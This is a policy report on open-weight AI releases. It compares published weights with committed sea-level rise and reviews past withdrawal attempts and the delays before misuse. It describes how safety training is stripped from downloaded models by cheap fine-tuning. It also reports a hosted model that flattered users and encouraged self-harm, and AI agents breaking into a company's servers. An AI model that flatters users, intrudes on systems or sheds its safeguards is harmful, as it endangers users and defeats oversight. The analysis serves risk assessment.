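# Releasing AI model weights: an irreversible decision whose harms may come years later

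## Why published weights cannot be taken back, and what a release decision must settle

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Unlike other ways of offering a model, publishing its weights cannot be undone. Copies spread, and people keep finding new ways to use them. Anyone who makes or judges a release decision must therefore choose whether to assess the model as it performs today or as it might perform in the hands of someone with the methods of several years from now.

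### Weights, and what people do with them

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and a large model has billions of them. According to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), training on many examples sets these values, which determine how the model behaves. The trained weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing hardware, owned or rented, can run the model. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and training code to themselves, so specialists call these models "open-weight", while the press often calls them "open source".

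A closed model's weights stay on machines that the developer controls. People use the model over the internet, through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets their own software send requests), and receive only its answers.

Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, elicit its abilities and build software around it. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on additional data, which changes the weights to make the model better at some task. It needs far less money and skill than training from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. People fine-tune open models for minority languages and medical note-taking, but some do it to make a model as capable as possible at something harmful, which is called malicious fine-tuning. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, through better prompts, tools or further training.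 A weak test result does not prove that an ability is missing, because a badly worded question may get a poor answer from a model that could give a good one. An agent program, or scaffold, is software that passes the model's output to a web browser, a calculator or a command line, feeds the result back in, and repeats. A better agent program can make the whole system more capable without changing the weights.

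The safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks are either refusals trained into the weights or external filters that screen requests and answers. Neither kind holds up well on a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable, because the user runs the program that contains them. Fine-tuning removes trained refusals, often at little cost. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Most users will never do this themselves, but one person can do it and upload the result for others. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which means a model with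 its refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

### The controls that end at publication

When a developer hosts a model, users can reach it only through the developer. Toh and Jain note that this lets the developer monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these controls over a copy once somebody downloads it.

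Monitoring comes first, because a developer cannot act on misuse it never sees. Anthropic, which keeps its strongest models closed, found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. For a later model, Fable 5, the company also keeps customer data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. When people run a model on their own hardware, the developer receives no such records and has no account to close. The developer can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, though the NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

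A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to update every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but people who hold the old one decide whether to switch, and those who want the flaw will keep the old one.

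Shutting a model down is the bluntest control, and a developer that hosts the model can do it quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, disputed the reasoning and announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers to comply. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. An order could not switch off published weights in this way, because copies would already be on thousands of private machines.

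Some obstacles to misuse remain after publication, but they are mostly outside the developer's control. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Motivated misusers find copies elsewhere. The French developer Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that lets users pass files directly to one another, so no single party controls distribution. Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more effective. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of running and fine-tuning these models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, but adds that such an actor can strip the safeguards and republish the result for everyone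 else.

### A step in one direction

Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of harmful use. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.AI could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights.

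People on opposing sides of this debate agree that published weights cannot be taken back. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many technology companies signed in favour of open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same observation in his reply to the letter the same month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released".

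Developers can lose control of closed models too. Thieves could steal the weights, and the developer could no more recall those copies than published ones, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Rivals can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, and shutting down the original does not affect those models. Still, a developer that keeps its weights private retains most of its choices, including the option to withdraw the model, which it would lose by publishing them.

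### Commitment and realisation

Any harm from a release may come years later. Commitment is the moment after which nobody can take back an outcome or the risk of it, which for an open-weight model is when the weights are published. Realisation is the later time when the effect appears.

In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes its new model for hacking in March 2027, gives it the best agent program available, and finds that it can break into 1 of 20 practice networks. The developer judges this tolerable and publishes the weights. Over the next year, other people release a better agent program and a better set of training examples. In September 2028 a researcher uses both with the same weights and gets into 9 of the 20 networks. In November a criminal group uses the same method to attack a hospital.

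The developer published the weights in March 2027, and the harm occurred in November 2028. The release-day capability, meaning what someone could do with the weights using the methods available at publication, was 1 in 20. The eventual capability as of September 2028 was 9 in 20. The March test was carefully done and measured what it was meant to measure. If the model had been hosted, the developer could have repeated the test in September and closed access before November.

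A forecast of what a released model will eventually be able to do needs a date, such as September 2028, so that it can be checked. The capability that people can get from the model with a given amount of effort should not fall over time, because the methods available on release day remain available to anyone who wants them. How fast it rises is an empirical question.

The difference between a model's risk at release and its risk later is easy to confuse with the difference between a model as published and one an attacker has modified. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of the default model and of malicious versions that OpenAI fine-tuned itself for biological, chemical and cyber tasks. OpenAI concluded that even the malicious versions did not reach the level it classes as High. Tse and colleagues want every frontier open-weight release judged this way,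 by what a well-resourced actor could extract. This is a much better test than asking the default model some dangerous questions. But it covers only the attack methods available at release, which in OpenAI's case were those of August 2025, so a developer can pass it honestly without examining the risk at later dates.

A higher eventual capability does not necessarily mean that the release caused more harm. In March 2027, the developer committed to a risk. The criminals might never have attacked, or the hospital might have fixed the vulnerability. The criminals might also have had a stronger open model by then, in which case the earlier release added little. Marginal risk is the risk from what a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. For a delayed harm, one has to estimate it for the later date as well as the release date.

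### What openness gives, and goes on giving

The case for publishing is strong for most models. Groups that could never afford to train a capable model can study and adapt one. Hospitals and banks can process confidential records without sending them to another company. Researchers need the weights to examine a model's internal workings, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims. The Microsoft letter also cites competition, lower cost and freedom from dependence on one provider. It offers no measurements, and many signatories sell chips, computing or services that benefit from open models, but even its critics agree on these points. Amodei, whose company competes with open models, calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

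The two sides disagree about defence. The letter argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models. A 2026 incident supports this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models mistook the work for an attack, CBS News reported. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while vaccines and other defences take years. The letter can be right about cyber attacks and Amodei about biology, so a release decision probably has to treat the two risks separately.

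These benefits last for the same reason that the risks do. In the invented case, the better agent program of 2028 helps the hospital's security staff as well as the criminals, and someone may fine-tune a version for a language that nobody had considered in 2027. Permanence is also useful to users in itself, because a firm can keep running weights it has downloaded, whereas customers lost Fable 5 all at once when Anthropic switched it off. A comparison that counted later harms but only today's benefits would be biased against release.

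### The questions to answer

Someone deciding on a release has to settle the following, and the order matters because the later answers rest on the earlier ones.

1. Can anyone measure an effect that is already committed but has yet to appear? Climate scientists do this for sea-level rise, much of which past warming has fixed in advance, and it needs checking how far their approach suits model weights.
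2. What happened after earlier releases? The record bears on whether withdrawal has ever worked and on how long misuse took to appear.
3. What can the weights do on release day when testers work on them as an attacker would?
4. How much more will the same weights do by a stated later date?
5. What will rival models and defenders be able to do by that date?
6. Which standard should decide: present capability, eventual capability, or the value of waiting until more is known?
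7. If the weights are to go out, in what form and by what stages, and what could the developer still do afterwards?

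## How committed sea-level rise is measured, and how far the comparison with model weights holds

If greenhouse gas emissions stopped tomorrow, the seas would go on rising for centuries. Climate scientists' methods for estimating this rise are a useful starting point for working out what a published model will eventually be able to do, although the two cases differ in several ways that affect the answer.

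### Why the water goes on rising

Seas rise mainly because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Global average sea level rose by about 0.20 metres between 1901 and 2018. *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, 2021) attributes 38% of this rise to expansion and 41% to ice loss from glaciers. It is a chapter of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

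The ocean and ice sheets both respond slowly to warming. The ocean has absorbed about 91% of the extra heat the Earth has retained since 1971, most of it in the upper layers. Deep water takes centuries or millennia to exchange with the surface, so heat keeps moving down and the water keeps expanding long after surface temperatures stabilize. Ice sheets also take centuries to adjust to a warmer climate.

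Air temperature, unlike sea level, is expected to stay roughly constant once people stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023), a review article, explains that two effects roughly cancel. The amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere falls, which cools the surface, while the ocean takes up less heat, which warms it. The IPCC's best estimate of the further temperature change is zero, with an uncertainty of about 0.3°C either way for a world that has warmed by 2°C. So the later rise in the seas is mostly a delayed response to warming that has already happened.

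*Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "committed" from "realised" sea-level rise. For an emissions path that leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, it cites an estimate of 0.6 metres of realised rise by that year. The committed rise for the same warming is about 6.4 metres, which may take centuries or millennia to arrive.

### Setting emissions to zero

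Sea-level projections ordinarily assume that emissions continue in some pattern until 2100. Emissions from the 2080s and 2090s then dominate the later rise and hide the contribution of earlier decades. In *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) removed the later emissions to isolate the effect of the earlier ones.

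The researchers used five standard scenarios for this century, from very stringent cuts to very high emissions. For each scenario, they created separate cases in which emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and the other main greenhouse gases fell to zero at the start of each decade from 2020 to 2100. They phased out shorter-lived pollutants over 45 years, because removing those at once would cause a sudden jump in temperature. They ran each case to 2300 in MAGICC, a simple climate model with a sea-level component, using 600 different sets of parameters to represent uncertainty. The sea-level rise by 2300 is the commitment from all emissions up to the chosen date, and the difference between the results for two dates is the contribution of the years between them.

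| Emissions path | Emissions stop in | Median rise by 2300 | Likely range (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 2020 | 0.29 m | 0.20–0.41 m |
| Similar to current policies | 2050 | 0.58 m | 0.41–0.88 m |
| Similar to current policies | 2090 | 1.08 m | 0.69–1.77 m |
| Very stringent cuts | 2090 | 0.44 m | 0.30–0.63 m |
| Very high emissions | 2090 | 3.02 m | 1.87–4.98 m |

All the figures are relative to the average sea level for 1995–2014. Emissions up to 2020 had already committed the world to about 0.29 metres of rise, and three more decades of current policies would double that. Emissions up to 2090 under current policies would make the sea about 0.64 metres higher in 2300 than it would be under very stringent cuts.

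Nauels and colleagues acknowledge limits to these estimates. They calibrated MAGICC, a simplified model, on more complex ones, so it can reflect only the uncertainties in those models. It cannot fully represent how the Antarctic ice responds to warming, which is the largest unknown. The calibration also did not cover a sudden stop in emissions. They tested this case for Greenland's ice and found the results plausible, but they call for more systematic tests of the other components. An older method they ran for comparison gives higher figures under one of the low-emissions paths, so the estimates for stringent cuts may be too low.

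The seas will still be rising in 2300, but the team stopped there because it lacked good reference data for later dates. The IPCC has also charted committed sea-level rise over 2,000 and 10,000 years. A figure for 2300 therefore covers only the committed rise up to that date, much as eventual capability is what weights can do at a stated date.

### Stopping all training and releases

The same method can be applied to AI as a thought experiment. Suppose that from today nobody trains a new model from scratch or publishes any more weights. How much would the abilities of the weights already in circulation still improve?

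A forecast of what criminals will do with AI in 2028 mixes the effects of existing models with those of models nobody has trained yet, just as an ordinary sea-level projection mixes the effects of past and future emissions. A freeze removes the effects of future models or emissions. Running the forecast with a freeze the day before a release, and again with a freeze the day after, would isolate what that release adds.

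In the invented case of the hacking model, the weights got into 1 of 20 practice networks in the developer's March 2027 test and 9 of 20 by September 2028. Suppose an older open model from another developer could get into 7 by then with the same improved tools. If all new releases were frozen the day before publication, the best open weights would get into 7 networks by September 2028, and if the freeze came a day after publication, they would get into 9. The release's own contribution is therefore the two additional networks it committed the world to by that date, not the 1 in the developer's test or the 9 measured later. In the real world, without a freeze, other developers would also publish new models by September 2028, which would change the calculation again.

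The freeze needs a careful definition. It must still let people who hold published weights fine-tune them, since this is one of the main ways old weights improve, and let them write agent programs and buy faster hardware. It is less clear whether they may also train those weights on the answers of a stronger closed model that existed before the freeze. Allowing this would probably give a higher result. Climate science has had the same difficulty. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* distinguishes the warming that would follow if emissions stopped from the warming that would follow if the atmosphere kept its present composition. People confuse the two when they speak of "warming in the pipeline". A claim about what an open model is "bound" to be able to do would be just as ambiguous without a statement of what was frozen and until when.

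A commenter on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates commitment from realisation for weights, arguing that the spread of open weights is irreversible at once, while what people can elicit from them will change. The example is Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta published in July 2024. Later methods made it possible to turn it into a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which nobody could do when Meta released it. It would have become the strongest open reasoning model if the Chinese developer DeepSeek had not published its own, which was cheaper to run. The commenter also predicts that people will probably be able to give Llama 4, then a few weeks from release, dangerous abilities that the best closed models had yet to gain. This is a conjecture, but the Llama 3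 example shows that the result of a freeze can be well above zero, because a freeze in the summer of 2024 that allowed further work on existing weights would have left room for this gain, provided that someone still worked out the method.

Specialists use "overhang" for ability that a model could already show if someone did the work to draw it out. In *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant takes the rise of reasoning models as evidence that such an overhang existed, but finds it unclear how much remains and suspects that it varies by task. Anthropic makes a lot of money from coding and has put great effort into Claude Code, its programming tool. The participant guesses that people have spent less than a tenth as many hours on agent programs for VendingBench, a test in which a model runs a vending business. If so, an old model may have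 little left to gain in programming and a good deal in less profitable work. A person judging a release would want a separate estimate for each dangerous task, and companies may have no commercial reason to improve performance on the tasks that matter most for safety.

### Emissions add up, but model releases mostly do not

Every tonne of greenhouse gas adds to the amount already in the air and so to the committed sea-level rise, which means researchers can work out the share that belongs to one source. *Modeling the Sea-Level Change from U.S. Vehicle Emissions* (2026) does this for one country's vehicles. Nauels and colleagues found that ice loss accelerates in a warmer world, so not every tonne adds the same amount to the rise.

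An attacker will normally use the strongest open model available for a given task, so the capabilities of different models don't add up. Two models that can each break into 7 of 20 networks do not let an attacker break into 14. Most releases therefore don't raise the maximum capability the world is committed to, but a few raise it a great deal. If the older model in the example could have reached 10 networks by September 2028, the new release would have added nothing to the maximum.

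The rule that a release matters only if it raises the best available ability has exceptions. A slightly weaker model that runs on a laptop can matter more than a stronger one that needs a data centre. A model that is weaker in general may still be the best open one at biology, and an attacker may use two models together for different parts of a job. More and cheaper models may also draw in more attackers, which would raise total harm even if the best available ability stayed the same. Still, model weights have no equivalent of a carbon budget, the total that humanity can emit before it passes a chosen temperature. A government could not sensibly allow ten releases a year and forbid the eleventh. It would have to ask whether each release raises the best available ability at some dangerous task.

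### Effort, and the chances to intervene

Committed sea-level rise happens without further human action, whereas published weights become more capable only if people invent better methods, and cause harm only if someone uses them to do so.

The first half of that difference is smaller than it looks. In the invented case, the people who wrote the better agent program and the training examples had no interest in attacking hospitals and were sharing results from their own projects. A developer deciding on a release has almost no influence over the thousands of people doing such work, and an attacker benefits without doing any of it. For both of them, the improvement comes almost as steadily as heat spreads into the deep ocean. It would stop only if people lost interest in the model, which could happen to one that few use.

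Unlike committed sea-level rise, publishing model weights commits the world only to a risk of harm, because misuse is a choice that people can deter, detect or make fail. The harm is also harder to forecast, because an attacker can look for the hospital with the worst security, while the height of the sea does not depend on where people have built dykes.

Both cases leave some room to act between commitment and realisation. For the climate, Kopp and colleagues describe two ways to do so. The first is to reverse the original cause. If temperatures fell quickly enough after a peak, the world might avoid much of the committed rise, but this is not guaranteed, because ice sheets that have begun to shrink may keep shrinking after the warming has gone. The second is to apply a different force, like pushing a cart that is rolling down a steep hill onto a gentler slope. They cite a proposal to pump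 seawater into the interior of Antarctica, which would take an enormous amount of energy.

Nobody can collect every copy of published model weights, but people can still limit the harm, and doing so is much cheaper than pumping seawater uphill to limit sea-level rise. A hospital can fix its software, a DNA supplier can screen its orders, and police can arrest a group that misuses the model. So although publishing weights is harder to undo than emitting carbon dioxide, its consequences are easier to change.

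People also need a warning to act in time. Kopp and colleagues note that some systems show signs of an approaching change, but that these signs help only if the change comes slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Researchers who keep testing old open models with new methods could provide such a warning. In the invented case, the September result came two months before the attack. Whether two months is enough depends on how fast hospitals can act, and there would have been no warning if the criminals had found the method first.

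### Models that forecasters can check

Sea-level scientists have more than a century of measurements to test their models against, but they still disagree about how high the sea could rise. Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, collected 74 studies published since the early 1980s and found that central estimates for this century had stayed fairly steady while upper estimates had varied widely. The upper estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s, from 0.6 to 0.9 metres by 2007, and from 0.5 to 2.5 metres since 2013.

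Researchers have measured gains on some fixed AI models, but nobody has a calibrated model that predicts, from what a developer knows on release day, what the weights will be able to do two years later. There is also no agreed unit of measurement. A metre of sea-level rise is the same length everywhere, but a score such as "9 of 20 practice networks" depends on which networks the tester chose.

The LessWrong comment about Llama 3 proposes, as a starting point, measuring open weights by the computing used to train them and by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, because both are fixed at publication. These measures would play the role that cumulative emissions play for sea-level rise. However, the link between them and later ability at a particular task is missing. Warming and sea level are linked by physical laws that will still hold in 2300. Future gains on fixed weights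 depend on inventions, and past inventions may be a poor guide to the next.

Opponents of restrictions emphasize this gap. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that arguments for holding back powerful models often rest on speculative projections. It proposes that regulators allow open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that meets a minimum threshold of confidence. The objection is fair against a single-figure forecast of what a model will do in three years. It is weaker against counting later gains at all, because a decision based only on release-day results also relies on a projection. It assumes that later gains will be zero, which the Llama 3 example contradicts.

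Sea-level projections have contained a similar mistake. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres this century, with an upper end well below the 0.88 metres in its previous report. According to Garner and colleagues, the upper end fell mainly because the 2007 range left out faster ice flow in Greenland and West Antarctica, which scientists could not yet predict well. The IPCC stated this in the report's text, but the range alone looked reassuring. When the IPCC included faster ice-sheet changes in 2013, the range rose to 0.26 to 0.82 metres. A release-day test that leaves out later methods may be reassuring for the same reason. A developer that cannot estimate the effect of those methods can at least state the omission next to the result.

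### Centuries and months

The rise that Nauels and colleagues calculate will take until 2300 to appear, whereas the delay in the Llama 3 example was less than a year. Planners can build sea defences over decades and move whole towns over a century or more. Kopp and colleagues suggest that even 6 to 9 metres of rise might do little harm if it took millennia, because people and ecosystems would have time to adjust. Hospitals and vaccine makers don't have comparable time to prepare before the abilities of open weights improve.

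The short delay helps forecasters. A prediction made in March 2027 about what a model will do in September 2028 can be checked after eighteen months, whereas nobody alive today will see whether the figure of 0.29 metres for 2300 was right. Repeated forecasts, with the methods and dates written down, could within a few years provide the calibration that forecasts about weights now lack. A developer or public institute would have to keep testing old models after most people had stopped caring about them.

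### The benefits that a release commits

A driver who burns petrol gets the benefit, a completed journey, the same day, but the carbon dioxide goes on affecting the sea for centuries. A figure for committed sea-level rise therefore measures only the harm.

A release commits the world to future benefits as well as harms, because later methods improve the weights' useful abilities along with the harmful ones. Anyone who wants the freeze experiment to inform a decision therefore has to run it on useful tasks too, with the same date and the same assumptions about methods.

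### Commitment as lost options

Aimée Slangen, a co-author of the work by Nauels's team, says in the Met Office press release *Deep emission cuts before mid-century decisive to reduce long-term sea-level rise legacy* (2025) that the choices of the coming decades will determine how many adaptation options remain for vulnerable coasts. *Lost options commitment* (Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues, 2023) turns a similar idea into a measure of which courses of action a policy today leaves open to later generations, instead of how high the sea will rise. Martínez Montero and colleagues object that the usual commitment studies rely on a few simple scenarios, such as zero emissions, which poorly capture people's ability to respond.

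The measure needs a target, a time horizon and a list of possible future actions. In the paper's example, the target is to keep the sea from rising more than 3 metres above its pre-industrial level, and the horizon is 2,000 years. The list combines three speeds of cutting emissions, three levels of removing carbon dioxide from the air and five options for reflecting sunlight back into space, including not doing so, which makes 45 courses of action. The researchers simulate all 45 from the state of the climate in a given year, and the commitment level is the share that misses the target.

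After very high emissions until 2050, more than half of the 45 options miss the target. After low emissions until 2050, many still meet it, and the lost options return by 2090 because that scenario includes removing carbon dioxide from the air from about 2075. After moderate emissions until 2050, most options still meet the target, but all of those need carbon removal or long-lasting sunlight reflection. The percentage alone doesn't show this, so it has to be read with the list of surviving options.

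The measure suits model weights in one important way, because publication removes options at a known moment. For the invented hacking model, the target could be that no group uses it to break into a hospital before the end of 2029. The developer can do nothing, add filters or suspend access, and hospitals can repair their software slowly or quickly, which makes six combinations. Suppose that quick repairs meet the target by themselves, and that filters or suspension meet it while the developer still hosts the model.

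| Developer's response | Hosted, slow repairs | Hosted, quick repairs | Published, slow repairs | Published, quick repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | target missed | target met | target missed | target met |
| Adds filters | target met | target met | target missed | target met |
| Suspends access | target met | target met | target missed | target met |

While the developer hosts the model, one combination in six misses the target. Once the developer publishes the weights, filters and suspension no longer affect the copies, and three in six miss. The three that still meet the target all depend on quick defence by the hospitals. Quick defence may not be possible against a biological threat, where a vaccine might take years, so only the slow columns apply. One combination in three then misses the target while the model is hosted, and all three miss after publication. The measure therefore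 separates the two kinds of threat without requiring an exact prediction of how capable the model will become.

The commitment level still depends on a forecast. Martínez Montero and colleagues could run their 45 courses through a climate model, whereas each "met" or "missed" in the table above is a guess. A yes-or-no guess is easier to make and to argue about than a number, but it depends on the same unknown gains. The percentage also depends on how the analyst divides up the list. If the developer could choose between five kinds of filter that worked equally well, the hosted case would have 14 combinations and only one would miss, so the commitment level would fall from 17% to 7% even though the model and the threat were the same. The climate team checked that its results changed only gradually when it varied the target, and that they settled once the horizon was long enough. An analyst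 of weights should run the same checks, and should treat the percentages as less informative than the table they come from.

A target that concerns only harm counts only the options that publication closes. If the target is instead that clinics without reliable internet can use the model by 2029, publishing the weights can meet it and hosting the model cannot. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, although clinics that needed the model in the meantime will have gone without it. A developer that publishes them permanently loses its filters and its power to suspend access.

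## What past releases show about withdrawal and about the delay before misuse

In the four cases below, developers tried to withdraw model weights between a few hours and about two years after the files became public. Copies stayed available each time.

### Four attempts to withdraw a model

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, only to researchers it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to get through several torrents. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright request to GitHub, a code-sharing site, asking it to remove a repository that Meta accused of hosting the model or helping people download it, along with the linked copies that other users had made. GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in that network. Clement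 Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also warned users not to upload the weights, Vice reported. These steps worked against websites whose owners respond to legal requests, but a torrent has no such owner, so anyone with the link could still download the weights from other users.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster. Its researchers released this family of language models in April 2024, and the release post called the largest the best open model in Microsoft's internal tests on highly complex tasks. Microsoft deleted the model within hours because the researchers had skipped a required test for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive output. In an apology on 16 April, quoted by Android Authority, they promised to finish the test quickly. By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted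 Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had also put the largest version in its public playground. Nobody had found WizardLM-2 to be dangerous, but people kept using it without the toxicity test that Microsoft required before release.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from Hugging Face in August 2024, after the model had circulated for about two years. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a December 2023 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory identified this lightly filtered model as the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. The study also found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, the index of online pictures that developers had used to train the model. The organisation behind LAION took the index offline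 immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later. Cleaning the index does not change models already trained on it, so David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, also called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models". Runway said its removal was a planned retirement of research models that nobody was maintaining, though it came days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available.

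The same file remained easy to find. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a Hugging Face page by the user ZXC172, offers an "archival re-upload" that was still online in July 2026. The page also links to another copy whose hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, matches that of Runway's original, which means the two files are identical.

Microsoft withdrew a second model in 2025. On 25 August it published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech by up to four speakers. On 5 September Microsoft announced on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose and had removed the code. Volunteers had made a backup the day before. Their version, vibevoice-community (2025), links to the weights of both the smaller and the larger model. They have since added software for fine-tuning it to a new language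 or voice, which also makes it more useful to anyone who wants to imitate a voice. A Hugging Face page titled *VibeVoice*, which duplicates another user's re-upload, still carried the larger model in August 2026. Microsoft's own page still lists a link to the smaller model's weights, but the online demonstration is switched off.

Microsoft also had less legal power over these copies than Meta had over LLaMA. Meta had never given the public permission to share its model, but Microsoft had released the VibeVoice code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. A developer that publishes on such terms and later withdraws its release can remove its own copy and ask hosting sites for help, but it has little basis for a copyright claim.

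The people who kept these models available had harmless motives. ZXC172 wanted to preserve an old model for testing, and the VibeVoice volunteers wanted to keep using a tool they liked. A developer that hopes to withdraw a popular model if something goes wrong should expect ordinary users to make it available again, possibly on the same day.

### From release to misuse

To measure the delay between release and misuse, we would need to know when the developer published the weights, when someone first misused them, and when any new method that made the misuse possible became available. Usually only the first date is certain. The table therefore lists the delay from release to the earliest dated report of misuse found for each case. This is the longest the delay could have been, and the first misuse may have come much sooner.

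| Model and misuse | Published | Dated report | Longest possible delay | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-TTS, uses outside its stated purpose | 25 August 2025 | Microsoft had removed it by 4 September 2025 | 10 days | No new method on record |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, explicit imagery | 2022 | Stanford report, December 2023 | Under 2 years | People built and shared modified versions |
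| Stable Diffusion models, deepfakes of identifiable people | From 2022 | Count of variants, May 2025 | Under 3.5 years | Cheap fine-tuning on home computers spread |
| Meta's open models, alleged Chinese military use | From February 2023 | Policy report, July 2025 | 29 months | Not documented |

VibeVoice was misused quickly, probably because it could already do what misusers wanted, which was to copy a voice from an audio sample without further training. Microsoft had foreseen the danger. In the model's documentation, it prohibits imitating a real person without recorded consent and says it built a spoken notice and a hidden watermark into the generated audio. Someone testing the model on release day could have found that it imitates voices well. Because that capability was enough for the harm, a forecast of later gains would have added little.

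Deepfakes, or realistic fake images of real people, depended more on what users did after the release. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, many of them built on Stable Diffusion. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, and many signalled an intention to make intimate images without consent. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, although the hosting sites' terms forbid them. The original weights may contain nothing about a particular private person, but a user can add that person's likeness in minutes by fine-tuning the model on a small set of photographs with a good home computer. A tester who examined only the published weights in 2022 would have missed most of this, but one who considered how people could fine-tune them might have anticipated it.

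People surely made deepfakes before the delay of up to 3.5 years in the table had passed, but they did so at scale only later, as fine-tuning became routine and websites made it easy to share the results. *International AI Safety Report*, in an update published in November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), states that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making child abuse imagery with AI. A similar change may explain this.

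The case of Meta's models is the weakest. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. If true, the allegation supports the paper's point that licence terms are hard to enforce. It isn't useful evidence about delay, because it doesn't establish when the work began, how well it went or whether it needed any method that was missing when Meta released the weights.

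These cases suggest that misuse comes quickly when the weights can already do the harmful task, and more slowly when someone must first invent, package or spread a method. Four cases are too few to establish this as a rule, but they show that when a harm depends on further work by users, little misuse in the first year is poor evidence that the harm won't come later.

### Safeguards now fall within hours

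Removing a model's trained refusals used to take time and expertise. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026 carried by WXXI News, Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says the job once took a senior data scientist but anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. His company sells protection against such threats, but a test by journalists supports his claim. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, describes how reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with a freely available program and no specialist hardware. The program's maker told them he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

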